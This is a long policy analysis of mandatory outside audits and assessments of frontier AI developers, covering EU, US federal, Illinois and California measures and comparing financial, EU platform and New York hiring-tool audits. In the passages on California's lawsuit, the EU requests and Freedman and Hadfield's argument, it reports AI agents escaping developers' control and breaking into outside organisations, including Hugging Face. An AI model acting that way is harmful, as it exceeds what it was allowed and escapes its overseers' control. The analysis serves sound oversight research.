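This second exception is a serious weakness while evaluators are so scarce. A developer could advertise in good faith for a month, find METR and Apollo Research fully booked, and release the model without any outside evaluation. But without the exception, a shortage of evaluators could delay every new model, and companies would be tempted to hire anyone who seemed qualified.

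The Code calls for an outside evaluation, which is narrower than an audit because the evaluators test the model but aren't asked to check whether the developer followed its own framework. Their reports go to the EU's AI Office with the developer's account of the model, and the developer may have to publish only a summary.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with evaluators. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act, but they can propose their own way of doing so, which need not involve an outsider.

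### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, 17 days after Illinois enacted its law, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill with four other sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside review. Larger developers would have more duties, and the largest would have to meet all of them.

| Tier | Size over the preceding 36 months | Main duties added |
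|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum, but must have trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; undergo a compliance audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months |

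The federal bill's size test for audits counts AI spending as well as revenue, while Illinois counts only revenue. Fenwick, the hypothetical developer with $600 million in revenue in 2027, would need an audit in Illinois, but not under the federal bill if it had spent only $900 million on AI over three years. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A laboratory with no revenue would need neither audit, however dangerous its models.

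#### The yearly compliance audit

The drafters seem to have borrowed most of this part from Illinois. The rules on the auditor's competence and financial ties and the list of what the report must contain are nearly identical. The auditor wouldn't need a licence. Audits would begin a year after enactment, or 90 days after a company first qualified as large.

There are four important differences:

- The federal auditor would be entitled to see personnel and systems as well as documents, which would settle the doubt in Illinois about interviews.
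- The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill assumes, would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. A developer could no longer pass by keeping a set of very weak promises.
- Penalties would run to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A company that skipped its audit for a year could owe up to $365 million.
- The auditor would check only the framework. In Illinois the audit also covers reports on new models and misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

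The bill is unclear about how much of the audit report federal officials would see. One clause gives them a redacted copy, but another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version. If the second clause governs, federal officials would see more than Illinois officials can.

#### Licensed assessors for the largest companies

The licensed IVO would have the harder job of judging whether a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, including for models that only the company's staff use. The Illinois audit does not cover this question.

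To get a licence, an organisation would have to show the Under Secretary that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. It could hire specialists for parts of the work but would remain responsible for the whole assessment, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend for a lead auditor. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

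The IVO would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back bad news. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any faults, and the IVO would have another 7 days to give its opinion of the plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send the government a formal response and publish a redacted copy. If officials thought the redactions were too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review them against the full text.

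If a change between reports meant that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to report it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The system would be much closer to bank examination than anything METR does at Anthropic, because the Secretary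 could act on the assessor's findings.

The bill's weakest part is its standard for passing. It treats mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an IVO expected a model to save a million lives through new medicines, but saw a 1 percent chance of it causing a disaster that kills ten million people. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, so the model would pass, though many people would reject that gamble. Two honest IVOs could also reach opposite verdicts because one was more optimistic about medicine, and a company would have an incentive to hire the more optimistic one. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, which might reduce such differences, but Congress would still be leaving private firms the hardest decision, which is whether a model's benefits justify its risk.

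The company would still choose its IVO and presumably pay it. IVOs would have to report their funding sources, and Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the market had enough licensed IVOs and how independent they were. IVOs would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This immunity is probably necessary, since a non-profit of METR's size couldn't insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, but it removes one of the usual penalties for careless work.

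These assessments might also start late. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with capacity to take a client. If the department used all 180 days, the duty would begin about 18 months after enactment at the earliest. It would never begin if no organisation could prove that it was independent of the industry.

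#### State law and current status

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, describes the aim as a uniform national standard, so the sponsors presumably mean to override Illinois's audit requirement. The word "new" might let Illinois argue that its existing law survives. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal rules.

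The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. That seems backwards, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 already appear to fall below 10^26 operations. Congress would have to amend the law to cover such models, and until it did, the law would stop states from covering them.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925 and shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill had gone no further by early September, and it will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

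#### What changed from the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had circulated an earlier version in June as part of a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research. Under that draft, a single licensed IVO would both audit a developer's compliance and assess whether its safety practices were adequate.

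The July bill separates auditing compliance from judging whether safeguards are adequate, and requires a licensed assessor only for very large developers. An unlicensed firm could do the yearly compliance audit, which more companies would have to undergo. This makes sense because few organisations can judge whether safeguards are adequate. But a developer that spent $9 billion on AI over three years would now face no outside judgement of whether its safeguards were adequate, even though its models could be nearly as dangerous as those of a company that spent $10 billion.

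The June version counted a company as large if its revenue in the previous year was more than $500 million, as in Illinois. The July version also considers spending, which is probably a better guide to who is building the most powerful models. It adds cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk, but excludes a model's help if the information it gives is already publicly available in similar form.

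### California's proposed ASSURE Act

On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. Her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face met SB 53's threshold for a report to the government, and that the public knows about such incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them.

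Under AB 1, the state would assign embedded evaluators to every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one.

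If the state assigned the evaluators, developers couldn't choose a lenient one or drop one that was about to report something embarrassing, as they could under the Illinois law and the federal bill. The evaluators would do roughly what METR does at Anthropic, but the company couldn't remove them. The state would still have to find enough qualified people. The spending test would also cover a laboratory that sells nothing.

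Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes the bill as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". He notes that the bill lowers the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore count as a frontier model in California, although Anthropic could lawfully leave it out of its framework in Illinois.

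Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill and hopes it will pass in similar form once some technical problems are fixed. Its prospects look better than those of most new bills. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas a co-author, and Mowshowitz writes that it carries out recommendations from the Newsom administration's own report on AI safety. Individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed it.

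Legislators filed several other AI bills the same day. One of them, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would limit how much of their computing power developers could use for AI research, a far more drastic step than an audit. Federal law could block AB 1. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, California probably could not require embedded evaluators at all.

The table compares these measures with the Illinois law.

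| Jurisdiction and measure | Status in December 2026 | Duty | Start date | Oversight of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law | Yearly compliance audit | January 1, 2028 | None; the law sets basic qualifications |
| California, SB 53 | Law | Disclosure and incident reports | January 1, 2026 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law | Disclosure and incident reports | January 1, 2027 | None |
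| California, SB 813 | Law | None for developers | State must act by January 1, 2028 | State designates IVOs |
| California, AB 1405 | Law | None for developers | January 1, 2029 | Compulsory state registry |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Law | Study only | Licensing bill possible in 2027 | Under study |
| European Union, Code of Practice | In force for companies that signed | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with two exceptions | August 2, 2025 | None; the developer checks qualifications |
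| United States, FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee at last record | Yearly compliance audit; for the largest, assessment at least every six months | One year after enactment for audits; later for assessments | Federal licence for IVOs, none for compliance auditors |
| California, ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Bill introduced December 7, 2026 | Embedded evaluators and risk assessments | None yet | State assigns the evaluators |

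## Would a legal mandate make audits standard practice?

Of the laws already passed, only the one in Illinois will make frontier developers undergo audits. Supporters of such laws expect a mandate to turn something a few developers have tried into something every large developer does. Their argument has four premises:

1. Voluntary audits will stay rare, because developers pay for them and control the terms.
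2. A mandate binds every developer it covers, including the reluctant ones.
3. Those developers will comply.
4. Auditors will appear to meet the demand.

If all four hold, audits should go from near zero to standard within a few years of a law taking effect.

*AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) makes most of the case for a legal mandate. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Like the sponsor of California's ASSURE Act, they object that the public has to rely on companies to disclose hacking incidents. After OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield think that evaluators,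 security companies and audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, but lack "a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation."

Brundage and colleagues add that if every developer has to pay for audits, none can gain a short-term competitive advantage by skipping them.

The Anthropic incident is a good argument for outside scrutiny but a weaker one for compliance audits. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-ins when they happened, and an auditor checking approval logs might well have missed them too.

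No audit mandate for frontier AI has taken effect yet, so the best evidence comes from laws that require audits of company accounts, online platforms and hiring software.

### Company accounts before the mandate

Voluntary audits can become common, as they did among American companies. Except in a few industries such as railroads, federal law did not regulate company audits until Congress responded to the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 required audited figures in the prospectus for a share issue and made it easier for investors to sue careless auditors. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required companies traded on stock exchanges to publish audited annual reports, and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules.

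Most public companies already had auditors before the 1934 audit mandate. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, used software to extract auditors' statements from the annual reports of 1,528 public companies. The share that hired an auditor rose from under 30 percent in 1900 to about 80 percent in 1933. The researchers estimate that the mandate raised the rate by 8 percentage points at most. From April 1932, the New York Stock Exchange asked companies that listed there to commit to annual audits. In 1933 the accountants' professional body told a Senate committee that almost all companies on the exchange already had independent auditors, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*.

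Companies had a selfish reason to pay for financial audits. Investors are more willing to trust managers they have never met with their money if someone independent has checked the books, so the company gets much of the benefit. An audit of catastrophic risk is different because most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the company. A developer that delays a release after a bad audit bears the cost of the delay, while everyone else shares the added safety. The first premise is therefore more plausible for AI than it was for financial accounts.

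Accounting audits also took more than thirty years to spread voluntarily. In early 2026, four of the eleven leading AI developers let METR assess risks inside the company, a slightly higher share than that of companies with an auditor in 1900. If AI audits spread at the same pace, the remaining developers would not all be audited until the 2050s, and few people who worry about AI would be happy to wait that long.

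Bourveau and colleagues also found that before the SEC was created in 1934, companies tended to choose auditors that had many clients and didn't depend heavily on any one of them, which are signs of competence and independence. If anything, these qualities mattered less to companies afterward. This should trouble supporters of mandates, because a company that only wants to satisfy the law can hire a lenient auditor, even if a demanding one would do more to convince investors.

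They also compared companies that the law forced to hire an auditor with companies that already had one, and found no significant difference in how the market value of their shares or the ease of trading them changed. The law might have raised trust in all companies at once, which this comparison would miss, but the researchers think that is less likely.

### What went wrong after the mandate

Congress gave the SEC authority to set auditing standards and supervise auditors, but at first the SEC left both to the accountants. Audits became normal business practice, but they did not become reliable. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* cites a government study that found about 10 percent of listed companies had to correct their published accounts at least once between January 1997 and June 2002.

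Auditors' incentives had changed in the meantime. Auditing fell from 70 percent of the major firms' revenue in 1977 to 30 percent in 2000, according to the PCAOB's *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*. Consulting and other services brought in the rest, often from audit clients such as Enron.

Congress responded to Enron's collapse with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. According to Coates (2007), in *The Goals and Promise of Sarbanes-Oxley*, the act's main goal was to fix the audits of public companies, and its most important part created the PCAOB, the board that inspects audit firms. Its inspectors visit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. They review some of each firm's audits to decide whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. The board then publishes a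 report on each firm.

Inspectors still find a lot of poor work. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that in 2023 they judged that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence in 46 percent of the audits they examined, and in 26 percent of those by the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). A failed inspection means the auditor hadn't done enough to know whether the company's accounts were right, though the accounts may have been correct.

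The rate for the four largest firms then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the 2025 figure. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 percent, and the post estimates the odds of such a large drop happening by chance at about 1 in 14,000. By the time the results came out, the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair left in July and only 5 in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026).

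The Big Four firms may really have improved. Inspectors were still finding faults at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, at rates of about a third (Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). But outsiders can't tell whether the Big Four improved because the inspection process is confidential. Even if an AI audit law came with an inspector, a later government could weaken the inspector without changing the audit requirement.

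### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer match for frontier AI because its audit requirement applies only to the largest online services, and the rules that auditors had to check were new. The European Commission designates these services, which are online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act, and must publish the report.

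All 19 services that had to be audited under the EU's Digital Services Act published an audit report in 2024, a year before the European Commission fined anyone under the Act. In 2025, 23 of 25 did. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) lists the two that had published nothing by December as the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX.

Auditors were willing to criticise their clients, at least on specific duties. In 2025 they gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, though a few failures among dozens of duties could be enough for that. Of the opinions on individual duties, 79 percent were positive, 15 percent were positive with comments and 6 percent were negative, down from 11 percent the year before. KPMG is itself one of the auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

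#### What critics found in the reports

Holznagel read most of the first-round reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and was disappointed. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law, and it let Meta define ambiguous terms. For many duties, EY therefore copied out the text of the Act and checked Facebook against Meta's reading of it. The Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that this option didn't stay on when users chose it on Facebook, but EY didn't mention the problem in its report.

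Holznagel also found little sign of ambitious testing. For example, EY reported inspecting a single submission to check that Facebook acknowledges complaints about illegal content. The large accounting firms expressly declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, although the Act's drafters wanted auditors who could examine algorithms.

Auditors gave no opinion on some of the most important duties. EY skipped 14 provisions in its Facebook audit because the Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that EY hadn't seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this practice to guidance from an industry group to which several large audit firms belong, and suggests that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. If auditors took the same approach in Illinois,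 an investigation by the attorney general could leave the audit with no opinion on the issues that most concerned the public.

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter) in the first round, ignored the industry guidance and was the only auditor to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on assessing and reducing those risks and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO followed the guidance and withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. According to KPMG, X's second audit contained no negative opinion on any individual duty.

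Only two of the 19 original platforms changed auditors, and companies can have good reasons to do so. But the one auditor that was openly critical on risk lost its client. Under the Illinois law, the hypothetical developer Larkfield could replace its auditor, Osier, before any criticism became public.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has a much worse record. Since July 2023, it has required employers that rely heavily on automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to get an independent audit of those tools every year for bias by race and sex. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tools.

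For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent).

These figures can't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers needed an audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and reach opposite conclusions about whether they were covered. The compliance rate would be 90 percent if only 20 of the employers had a covered tool, but 9 percent if 200 did. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer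 has broken the law.

Employers also had reasons to avoid an audit. Fines for ignoring the law were at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit that showed bias might help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers stopped using the tools altogether. That could count as a success if the tools were biased, but the law's supporters wanted auditing to spread.

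The city did little to find out who was covered. The State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department in charge. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These companies had at least published an audit, so companies that hadn't may have been worse.

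Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. But it declined to look systematically for violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. Applicants who never learn that software rejected them are unlikely to complain, so the systematic search was probably the most important recommendation the department rejected.

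### Why the three mandates had different results

| | US company accounts | EU platforms | New York hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | Companies traded on stock exchanges | 25 services named by the Commission | Unknown; each employer decides whether its tool counts |
| Where audits appear | Annual reports | Published audit reports | Each employer's own website, with no central collection |
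| Supervision of auditors | Profession supervised itself until 2002; PCAOB since then | EU rules on method, but no dedicated inspector | None |
| Regulator | SEC | Commission, which had opened 15 investigations by the end of 2025 | City department that mostly waits for complaints |
| Audits found | About 80% of companies before the mandate, and at most 8 points more because of it | 19 of 19, then 23 of 25 | 18 among 391 employers |

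A known list of covered firms and a public filing seem to matter most for whether audits happen. Anyone could see that Temu's report was missing, but a New York employer without a report might not have broken any rule. The EU got nearly complete filing without a dedicated inspector of auditors, and American companies hired auditors for decades before the PCAOB existed.

Audit quality depends more on supervision and an active regulator than on a mandate. The law required audits of American companies, but no outside body inspected the auditors until 2002, and the failures under that system included Enron. In Europe, platforms filed their audit reports on time, but the auditors left the hardest questions unanswered.

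Three cases can't prove this, and they differ in other ways too. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. An AI developer in Illinois could owe at most $3 million for a single repeated violation. Big platforms also have large legal departments, unlike many employers in New York.

### How frontier AI compares

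Frontier AI developers look more like Europe's platforms than New York's employers, because only about a dozen lead the field and journalists and researchers follow them all closely. Illinois will also require each large developer to publish its audit report and send it to two state offices, so a missing report should be easy to spot.

A mandate's weak point is that outsiders may not be able to tell whether it covers a developer. They can estimate revenue fairly easily, but developers usually keep the computing power used to train a model secret. If a developer published no audit and said it had trained all of its models with fewer than 10^26 operations, outsiders would be in much the same position as the students in New York. This is plausible, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 appear to fall below that threshold.

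Daniel King, of the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, sees a different problem with the same threshold in the federal FRONTIER Act. More efficient training could let very capable models fall below it. King suggests that a model should also count as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any of several benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce. This would also make it much harder for a developer to leave the list quietly, because outsiders could run the benchmarks on any public model. The change would be a clear improvement, though a developer could still hide a capable model that it used only in-house.

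A mandate is also hard to enforce outside the state or country that passes it. Illinois could not easily force an audit on a Chinese developer that has no office in the state and simply publishes its models' weights.

With those exceptions, developers will probably comply, at least in the narrow sense of publishing something called an audit. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law, and breaking it openly would embarrass them. If a developer complies badly, the consequences will depend on enforcement, which has no record yet.

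A shortage of experts may not reduce the number of audits much, but it could easily make them shallower. All 19 platforms found an auditor in the DSA's first year, even though the work was new, and EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits. Large accounting firms could probably audit AI developers too, but specialists like METR remain scarce.

The biggest disadvantage for AI auditing is its lack of agreed standards. Accountants had agreed on many of their rules by the 1930s, largely through the efforts of the New York Stock Exchange and their own professional body. Over that decade, auditors moved from vouching for a company's financial position to giving an opinion on whether it had followed accepted accounting principles. Auditors of AI developers have no such principles. In Illinois they will mostly have to use the developer's own framework, roughly as EY used Meta's definitions.

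### Other ways to make audits normal

Insurers, as well as legislators, could give developers a reason to get audited, by refusing to cover companies without an audit or charging them more. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because they can't estimate the risk, and that audits would give them better data. But insurers currently lack the audits they would need to set a price, and developers have little reason to buy audits for insurers that won't cover them. Brundage and colleagues want regulators to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, which might break this deadlock.

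But insurance works badly for the largest disasters. If a developer's policy pays up to $1 billion and one of its models causes $100 billion in damage, the insurer loses no more than it would in a $1 billion disaster, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $99 billion. Insurers could make audits common for everyday failures, such as faulty code or leaked data, while neglecting the risks that frontier audits are mainly for.

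Government customers have more direct leverage. Brundage and colleagues propose making audits a condition of public contracts, with stricter terms for uses such as health and defence. In many cases, an agency could do this without a new law. A developer that had paid for an audit could also show it to private customers. But an agency that badly wants the most capable model may waive the condition, and a developer that sells nothing to governments could ignore it.

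Audits of company accounts became standard mainly because investors wanted them. A stock exchange could in principle ask AI developers for a safety audit before listing their shares, much as the New York Stock Exchange asked companies for audited accounts in 1932. Investors would have good reason to ask about risks that could bankrupt the company, but less reason to ask about a risk that falls mostly on other people, or to want an auditor who might delay a profitable release.

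In 2023, Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed another approach, regulatory markets. The government would set a goal, such as keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, and license private regulators that compete to find the best way of reaching it. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors follow this idea. Regulatory markets still need a law, so they are a different kind of mandate.

Fathom argues that competition would let assessors improve their methods faster than legislators could rewrite a statute, and that the government could revoke the licence of any assessor whose work failed in practice. King expects companies to avoid assessors known to be slow or incompetent, but companies might also avoid those known to be strict. X's change of auditor suggests this is a real danger. The threat of losing a licence only helps if the government notices lenient work before a disaster exposes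 it.

These routes would work better alongside a mandate than in place of one. A legal minimum would stop developers from opting out of audits, while insurers and customers who relied on the reports would give developers a reason to hire a better auditor than the cheapest qualified one.

### Could audits become a paper exercise?

Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise. Audits under the DSA show how this might happen without anyone breaking the rules. In 2025, 43 percent of the reports included a negative opinion on the specific duty to tell users promptly what the platform has decided about their complaint and how they can challenge it. In the first round, only X's auditor gave a negative opinion on the broad duties to assess and reduce risks to society. Auditors could easily check whether a notice had gone out on time, but they had no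 agreed way to decide whether a platform had done enough about disinformation, so they mostly checked that it had a documented process. A developer's safety framework contains both specific and broad promises, and its auditors would be just as tempted to concentrate on the ones that are easy to check.

Published audits can also make the industry look better than it is. Nearly all of the audits found in New York showed every group being selected at more than 80 percent of the rate for the most-selected group, a common rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could have decided that their tool wasn't covered or kept the audit to themselves without outsiders knowing.

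A shallow audit can still be useful. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* found the audits more useful on average than the platforms' own risk assessments. The audits revealed, for example, that Facebook counted users as "frequently" posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year. A similarly shallow audit of an AI developer might reveal how many hours of testing the company considers thorough, or how serious a warning has to be before it delays a release. Outsiders could then debate whether those standards are good enough.

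Annual reports can also go out of date before the next one is due, because the field changes so quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when one of them changes. If an auditor approved a developer's safeguards in March and the company gave the model new tools in April, the approval would lapse. Neither the DSA nor the Illinois law makes findings expire in this way, so a developer in Illinois could keep displaying a favourable audit long after it had replaced the models and safeguards the auditor examined.

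## How strong is the objection that the new rules have no enforcement record?

The Illinois law could not have produced an audit by December 2026, because its audit requirement begins in 2028. Sceptics can fairly object that a new legal duty is weak evidence that developers will comply. New York City's law on hiring software also required audits, but investigators found very few.

The objection combines three claims, which need different evidence:

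- No audit has fallen due yet, so nobody has seen how a reluctant developer responds to the duty.
- No regulator has penalised a frontier developer under the new laws, so nobody knows what a breach costs in practice.
- Congress, the courts or the states may change or override the rules before the first audit.

### No audit has fallen due

The new rules have no enforcement record, and they will still have none throughout 2027. That is poor evidence about compliance, because a law has no enforcement record before its deadline, whether developers will all obey it or all ignore it.

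The wait could be longer because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. On a strained reading, a developer that already qualifies as large could publish a year-long first audit as late as January 30, 2030.

Outsiders will get some evidence much earlier. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that file the ownership statement required from January 1, 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York never had such a list. A company's absence from the Illinois list won't prove that it broke the law, because it may have trained nothing above 10^26 operations.

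### No regulator has imposed a penalty

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, longer than any other US law on frontier AI. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the first public allegation that a company had violated it. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." A violation could have cost the company millions of dollars, but no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

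California did sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The first page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

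Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

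The case weakens the objection somewhat. A regulator sued a leading developer within four months of an incident, over broken internal policies and misleading assurances, which are the sort of thing a compliance audit should examine. He probably relied on older laws more because SB 53 is narrow than because he was timid, since it was doubtful whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack.

But the case also suggests that officials may struggle to get information from developers. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstructing the state's investigations. If the accusation is accurate, a developer can keep even a determined attorney general waiting for weeks. Illinois officials, who will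 routinely get only redacted audit reports, could have the same trouble.

#### The European Union's first requests

The EU has moved faster under its new rules. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the Office as very cooperative before that date.

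*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. A company that answers with half-truths risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, 3 percent is €300 million, roughly a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside organisations and it judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.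 So a regulator that can impose large fines asked about external evaluation within its first few months.

A request for information falls far short of a penalty. The Commission may also lack authority over these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is testing them, and lawyers disagree. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). It had not publicly done so by early December.

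| Law | In force | Public action by early December 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Watchdog's allegation against OpenAI | None reported |
| California, unfair competition and public nuisance | Long before AI | Subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI | Sought, not decided |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Formal requests to more than 30 companies | None reported |
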